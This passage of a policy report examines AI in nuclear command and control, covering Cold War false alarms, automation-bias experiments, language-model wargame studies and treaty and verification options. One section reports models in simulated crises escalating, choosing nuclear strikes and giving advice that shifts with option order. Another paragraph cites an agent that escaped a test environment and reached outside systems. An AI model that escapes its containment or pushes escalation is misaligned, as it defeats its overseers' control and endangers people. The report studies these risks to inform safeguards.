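In the more famous Soviet case, a new satellite system reported with "high reliability" in September 1983 that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his commanders it was a false alarm. Korducki (2025) explains in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and that radar had not confirmed the reported ones. He also distrusted the satellite system, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* describes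 his decision as a breach of his instructions.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom Korducki interviewed, doubts that Petrov prevented a war. Petrov was several layers below anyone who could order a launch, and Podvig says the leadership would have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If he is right, the leadership's willingness to wait protected against war more than Petrov's intuition did.

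In all these cases, people had a second source of information that the fault had not affected, and they used it long before the last step. The last step in the American procedure for a serious attack warning was a "missile attack conference" with the president, and Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever convened one. The declaration's sentence about the final decision would not have required any of the checks that worked, but the 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France would have, because it covers the people who inform the president.

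AI could make such checks harder. A program that merged radar, satellite and intelligence data into one assessment might leave officers with nothing independent to compare it with. Its mistakes could also be harder to spot than a jump from two missiles to 200 on a display, because AI errors often look plausible.

It is also unclear how much luck helped the crews. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. In 1985 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be fair, since starting bomber engines falls far short of launching missiles but could alarm an enemy who notices. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticisms, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have had worse results during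 a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias could defeat a human check even when an independent source is available, because people who trust the machine may not check that source. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, relied on AI in a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Usually, they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

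People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these percentages measure reliance on AI more than mistakes.

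A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured these mistakes among future army officers. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. The researchers estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians when they looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

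The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. West Point teaches its students about AI, which may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that because the cadets volunteered and were also better at identifying the aircraft in practice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they analysed is about what one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who keeps an answer the AI has just confirmed is not rejecting its advice.

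People have made both kinds of mistake in real accidents. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to an error in the automated system and partly to the crews' habit of relying on automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

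None of these percentages apply directly to a nuclear warning centre, where trained teams work together and know what is at stake. A finding from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, may matter more. People made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A warning system's rare errors could therefore be more dangerous if it was almost never wrong. The experiments also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they would notice an attack that the AI had failed to report.

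### Language models as national leaders

A military could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence or compare options for a president. Their behaviour in a simulated crisis therefore has some bearing on the advice a leader might receive.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and informed only that model.

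Over 21 games and 329 turns, Payne found that the nuclear taboo, the strong human reluctance to use these weapons, did not restrain the models. They did choose strategic nuclear attacks, but rarely. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made an opponent back down. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to make concessions or withdraw.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent of its games when there was one. Payne describes it as apparently passive in games without a deadline but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. A military that tested such a model without time pressure could badly misjudge how it would behave in an emergency.

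A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight American and Chinese models on single decisions, collecting about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, and in these the models chose from five options. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

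The models' inconsistency is more worrying than their aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on just 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models more likely to choose nuclear options. Advice can reasonably vary with the country or the circumstances, but not with the order of the options. An adviser who asked once would see one confident recommendation and might never learn that reordering the options would have changed it.

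*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Researchers had seen similar problems in older models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated in wargames, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. An aggressive answer is more troubling if experienced people would have chosen a milder one.

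These simulations can't predict what a real command system would do. No government is known to let a language model choose when to launch, and a model playing a character in a game may behave differently from one briefing an officer. Payne's games also had winners and losers, which may have encouraged aggression. The benchmark made models choose from a short list, and its designers say this format does not reproduce how people use models or should use them. The studies do show that a model's advice can depend on things that should not affect it, such as the order of a list. Someone who received such advice would need time and knowledge to question it.

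### How AI could give leaders more time

People make mistakes in a crisis too, and the false alarms are also evidence for using better machines. According to Hart and Goldwater, American officers held 78 conferences in 1979 about detections of possible threats to North America, and another 1,544 about routine matters such as natural heat sources or changes to the sensors. They held even more in the first half of 1980. A program that reliably recognised harmless events could let officers concentrate on the few that might be real. It would also help with the danger, which Brown raised with Carter, that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

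This could save a lot of time. In November 1979 the officers took almost six minutes to dismiss the warning, about as much time as the president would have had for a decision. A month earlier, a radar had mistaken a falling piece of a rocket for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Software that compared the object's path with those of known space debris might have identified it within seconds. The president would then have had no false warning to consider, and would have had more time in a real attack. Several governments made a similar point about AI's benefits when they declined to support resolution 80/23.

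A fair comparison must also include human failures. The crew of the *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification, and Brzezinski apparently wanted to retaliate before anyone had confirmed an attack. A well-designed program does not panic, and it could show officers that two sources disagreed, the kind of information that kept the Cold War alarms from escalating.

To support this case, a government would need to test a program on old false alarms that its developers had not used to train it. It would also need to run exercises in which only some crews had the program, with deliberate errors in both the program and the sensors. The results should include how often the crews were right, how long they took, and whether they noticed when the program was wrong. No government is known to have published such a test for nuclear warning.

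The lack of data on real nuclear attacks would limit any such test. Developers could measure how often a program raises false alarms much more accurately than how often it would miss an attack, especially if an enemy jammed sensors or disguised the launches. Simulated attacks are an imperfect substitute for real data. The false warning of November 1979 came from a simulated attack, so a program trained on simulations and given only the data on NORAD's display might have classified it as real with high confidence.

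Alarms are also hard to interpret because attacks are so rare. Suppose a program checks 2,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly calls one in every 10,000 an attack. It would raise a false alarm about once every five years. If the chance of a real attack were one in 1,000 each year and the program never missed one, only about one alarm in 200 would be real. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a very accurate program could still be wrong almost every time it reported an attack. In a severe crisis, an alarm would be more likely to be real, but nobody could calculate how much more likely.

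These problems don't justify keeping AI out of warning systems altogether. A program that flags a broken sensor or suggests a harmless explanation could prevent mistakes at little risk if officers still see the original data. The danger is much greater if the program replaces the separate sources or if commanders use the time it saves to demand faster decisions.

### Which of the declaration's demands this supports

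The sentence about the final decision is worth having, because a machine that launched missiles whenever NORAD's display showed a large attack could have started a nuclear war in 1979. But the evidence more strongly supports the declaration's call for more decision time. People needed minutes to discover that the warnings were false, and they may need longer to question a program whose errors look reasonable. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure also supports moving away from launch on warning.

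The evidence also supports "meaningful human control", if officials define it through practical requirements. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) adds two conditions to the usual ones of time and authority: decision-makers should know when AI has produced an assessment, and they should be able to challenge its assumptions. The false alarms suggest also requiring an independent source of data, since the authority to reject a warning helps little if decision-makers have nothing to check it against.

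The case for fail-safe reviews is strong. Before June 1980, NORAD could not see what its own computers were sending to other command posts, a problem a review might have found before it caused an alarm. NORAD's first attempt at a software fix also failed. The participants asked for reviews focused on AI, but test software and a cheap chip caused the American alarms, so reviews should cover ordinary faults as well. The European Leadership Network is right that states should repeat the reviews as the technology changes.

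The evidence gives less support to the proposed treaty against "reckless integration". It does support the treaty's focus on how carefully a state uses AI, because the same program could help one warning centre and mislead another, depending on the crew's training and whether they could still see the sensor data. But it does not show that a treaty would make states more careful than national rules would. The declaration's demands for a slowdown in AI development and limits on self-improving AI need separate arguments, because neither the false alarms nor the experiments tested such measures.

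## Could a treaty on AI in nuclear command be agreed and checked?

Nuclear-armed states could probably agree to ban machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, since few if any seem to want such machines. A treaty that also restricted the software used to produce warnings and war plans would protect against mistakes that are more likely to happen. But militaries want that software, and inspectors could not easily check how they use it.

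### What "reckless integration" would have to mean

Negotiators would have to replace the Rome Declaration's word "reckless" with a term that lawyers in rival countries would read the same way. The simplest rule would ban AI from nuclear command altogether, but it would probably outlaw equipment already in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* reports that American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has over 200 components and that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors. It is unclear whether these are trained models or programs with fixed rules, so negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as AI.

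Listing forbidden uses is more promising. In remarks to the Rome assembly, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, suggested rules that nuclear-armed states could adopt together or write into a binding agreement.

He wants "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop a command system from taking any step towards nuclear use or escalation without human approval. This would ban a machine that launches missiles by itself and, because it covers escalation, one that sends bombers into the air on its own. It would still allow a program to alert the president to an attack. Russia's Perimeter system would be a hard case, because duty officers reportedly launch the command rockets but the missiles then fire without any action by their crews. A treaty would have to specify whether one approval is enough for everything that follows.

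Kimball would also keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from "nuclear launch authority". He presumably means the equipment that sends and carries out launch orders, since the president needs the warning. The rule would then ban any data link through which a warning program could trigger a launch, whether because of a fault or because a hacker had taken it over. But it would not stop a president who believed a false warning from ordering a launch.

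His strictest rule is that AI-assisted software should not select targets, either for war plans or for "adaptive" targeting after a nuclear war has begun. This would ban a program that ranked strike options for a president. However, "select" is hard to define. A program that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images doesn't choose them as targets, but planners can only target launchers that have been found.

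None of these rules addresses recklessness itself. A treaty could instead require precautions, for example by forbidding a state to use AI in nuclear warning unless it had tested the program on past false alarms, kept an independent source of data and trained its officers to question the results. This would address the most realistic danger, a program that misleads people, but each government would probably judge its own precautions. More detailed proposals may come from the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce a menu of specific safeguards.

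### Why software is hard to inspect

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Between visits, each side could use satellites to count the other's silos, which are hard to move or hide quickly.

Software in a command centre is much harder to check. A government that showed a rival the code of its warning program would also reveal how to fool it, for instance which flight paths it ignores. The operators could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. If the program was a trained model, even inspectors with full access could not know how it would behave in an attack unlike any in the tests.

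The human role is even harder to inspect because it may depend on a setting. For example, the Pentagon's planned space-threat software must run in three modes, from an analyst in the loop to full automation. A nuclear warning system built the same way would look much the same to an inspector in all three modes, and officers could switch modes in a crisis.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an argument by Baker (2023) that verifying an AI treaty could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on things they can check, such as computer chips. That might work for limits on the largest AI models, which need enormous data centres, but it would work badly for nuclear command, because a missile-tracking program may need only a modest computer.

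According to the same review, Hickey (2024) draws on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to argue that inspectors need technical means to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones. The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to determine which kind of warhead a missile carried. A treaty on nuclear command could similarly ban every automatic link between warning and launch, with or without AI. A ban on "reckless" integration would be harder to check, because a careful state and a reckless one could be running the same program.

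States sometimes sign treaties they can't verify, with mixed results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no member ever has.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more encouraging precedent. Both promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement is legally binding and has no expiry date. But it provides for no inspections, and each side has to improve its safeguards only "as it deems necessary". Rivals can evidently accept legal duties about their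 own command systems if each decides for itself what those duties require.

### What other countries could check instead

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give a standing group of government experts regular reports on the AI tools in their command systems and how they reduce the risks. The experts could ask why a promise had disappeared from one year's report, or compare a report with budgets and contract notices. They could check the United States, which advertises many of its military software projects, much more easily than China or North Korea. A government could also leave a secret system out of its report.

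Alert levels are easier to observe than the use of AI in nuclear command. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev soon announced similar steps. Bombers on alert stand fuelled and armed near a runway, so satellites can help to show whether a country has kept such a promise. Promises about AI have the same weakness as the 1994 agreement between Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Outsiders could not see that change in the missiles' computers, and crews could reverse it within minutes.

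A state could remove the warheads from its silo-based missiles or pile earth on the silo lids, and satellites could detect crews undoing either step. Submarines are harder to check because they are meant to stay hidden. Nobody could tell from alert levels whether a country used AI in its warning centre. But if its missiles took a day to prepare, a false warning could not lead to their launch within minutes, whatever software produced it.

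### How a fail-safe review works

In a fail-safe review, a government gives a group of people access to secret information about its nuclear forces. Preferably, these reviewers don't run those forces themselves. They examine each step from the sensors to the weapons and ask what could cause a launch the country's leader did not intend, such as a broken chip, a forged order or an officer acting alone. They then check whether existing safeguards would prevent such a launch and recommend fixes.

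The United States did this as the Cold War was ending, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a commission in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. The commission finished its work in 1992, and most of its findings remain secret. The best-known change that followed was on submarines, where officers acting together had been physically able to launch missiles without a code from outside. By 1997 the Navy had locked a key needed for launch in a safe, and the combination arrives only with a launch order. This is a firebreak of the kind Kimball recommends, and it does not depend on trusting the crew or any software.

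In his July 2026 assessment of the Rome Declaration, Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network calls the declaration's request for fail-safe reviews "particularly valuable". He wants reviewers to check whether old safeguards still work once AI is present, whether anyone could corrupt the data or the results, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

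He cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. He argues that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough, and that separate barriers must keep it away from data and functions it isn't authorized to use. He doesn't think the case shows that a language model could break into nuclear command.

Governments could tell one another who led their reviews, which kinds of failure the reviews covered and how often they would repeat them, without revealing the weaknesses they had found. A rival would have to take much of this on trust. But a state has a strong interest in preventing its own weapons from firing by mistake, so it has less reason to cheat on a review than on a limit on its forces.

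### Arms control after New START

New START's limits and inspection rules lapsed in February 2026, though Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons. Governments that can't agree to limit missiles will struggle to agree on AI in nuclear command, because they can't see and count software as they can missiles.

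The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have their own forum, the P5 process. Gryazin thinks they should use it to develop a common agenda on human control, communication about incidents and how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems. This would suit Russia, which has said it prefers to discuss the subject among nuclear-weapon states.

American diplomats told the 2026 NPT conference that they had proposed multilateral talks on "strategic stability". Kimball found the offer vague and feared that talks among five countries with such different forces could become an excuse for doing nothing. He wants the United States to start separate talks with Russia and China immediately. In November 2026, the three countries' leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it.

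Kimball also proposes that all five states freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. By his count, the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, China has about 550, including empty silos, and Britain and France have 96 between them. The states could check most of this with their own satellites. A freeze would not restrict AI, but Kimball hopes it would make talks about AI in nuclear operations easier.

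Britain may offer another route to an agreement. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The announced subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not nuclear weapons. Human oversight could include nuclear decisions, and six of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the G20. But a summit mainly about the economy is an unlikely place for them to negotiate over nuclear command.

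### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments showed how much regulation of military AI they would accept. The meeting reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

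A group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, instead of holding the negotiations some had wanted, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that, according to the conference president, some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) adds that Israel also opposed binding rules.

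UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) was more critical and regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

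The Geneva talks are a discouraging sign for a treaty on nuclear command, although they don't cover it. Three nuclear-armed states resisted binding rules even for conventional weapons, which they are usually less secretive about.

However, governments resist these rules partly because they consider autonomous weapons useful. They have much less reason to want a machine that could start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, now or in the future. If so, a treaty against automatic launch would be easier to agree than the Geneva rules, but it would also prevent less, because governments would be unlikely to do what it bans anyway. A ban on AI-assisted targeting would probably meet as much resistance as the Geneva rules, because militaries want those tools.

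Some observers told Reuters that states should consider regulating autonomous weapons outside the UN framework, where no single country could block an agreement. This would help little with nuclear command, because a treaty without the nuclear-armed states would have no command systems to regulate. Those states have already stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

### The choice between voluntary statements and a treaty

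The best argument for voluntary statements is that rivals make them. Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about human control only months after China had suspended arms control talks. In its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, which Kimball quotes, Russia assured other countries that people and their judgment have "a decisive role" where nuclear weapons are concerned. It did not specify which decisions this covers, but it referred to strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that people will remain in control, which is further than any treaty on the subject would have got by now.

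Governments can also update a statement easily. Rhea Kanuparthi's *Primer on Nuclear Declaration*, a guide to the laureates' 2025 Chicago declaration, argues that treaties will not be able to keep up with AI and recommends sustained dialogue to introduce and revise safeguards. Her objection is strong against a treaty that lists particular technologies but weaker against one that requires a person to approve every launch, because that rule would not need to change when the software does. Negotiators could also put the technical details in an annex that is easier to amend. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such an annex, which its members amended in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals.

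Supporters of a treaty want promises that outlast the governments that make them. Kimball calls "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate, and Trump and Xi are not known to have repeated the Biden–Xi statement, which supports his view. James Muller, a doctor who co-founded IPPNW, told the Rome assembly that individual nations caught up in disputes could not counter the danger. *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail* (Muller, 2026) called for a worldwide agreement.

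Treaties are less permanent than this argument suggests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. But it had to give six months' notice each time, which gave other countries warning and time to object, whereas a leader can abandon a voluntary statement without telling anyone.

A treaty would also be easier to agree before militaries come to depend on the systems it forbids. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a conference in California that April where more than 100 experts began to explore this kind of early arms control for AI. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a useful precedent. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit before the United States or the Soviet Union had put any there, although it gave neither country the right to inspect the other's satellites.

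Gryazin thinks the proposed treaty "deserves serious consideration" but would take time to negotiate, and that governments should take voluntary steps in parallel. These steps could establish habits that a treaty would later depend on. This approach is sensible, particularly since nobody has yet defined "reckless". But governments might treat the voluntary steps as a substitute for a treaty, as the United States and Russia may do with the next two years of talks in Geneva.

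### Steps that add decision time

Gryazin puts more weight on giving leaders time than on regulating the software. He writes that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make it harder to tell a malfunction from manipulated information or a real attack. He recommends mostly old measures. Notifying a rival of a missile test or a large exercise can prevent a false alarm, and a hotline lets leaders ask about an alarm when one occurs. De-alerting, which means making weapons slower to launch, gives everyone more time to check whether an alarm is real.

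His model for the notifications is the Vienna Document, a set of rules on conventional forces in Europe under which states exchange military information, announce large exercises and consult when tensions rise. An agreement on AI could begin with voluntary exchanges about each country's principles for human control, notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and special procedures for reporting AI incidents. It would not require any country to reveal how its nuclear command works.

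The Vienna Document also shows the limits of this approach. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops near its border. Russia didn't answer, which was itself a warning, and invaded later that month. Such rules can prevent misunderstandings between governments that want to avoid war, but they can't stop a government that has decided to attack.

Hotlines also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Gryazin wants governments to test their hotlines regularly and to include AI incidents and cyber attacks in the procedures for using them. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

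De-alerting would add the most time, and a state can begin it alone, as Bush did with the bombers in 1991. Land-based missiles would be harder to take off alert, because they are vulnerable in their silos and the Pentagon has opposed doing so. As a smaller first step, a state could keep its missiles ready but drop any plan to launch them on warning alone. Its leaders would then have no reason to act on a computer's report before they knew whether it was true. Other countries would find this change harder to verify than warheads in storage, because it would exist only in plans and orders.
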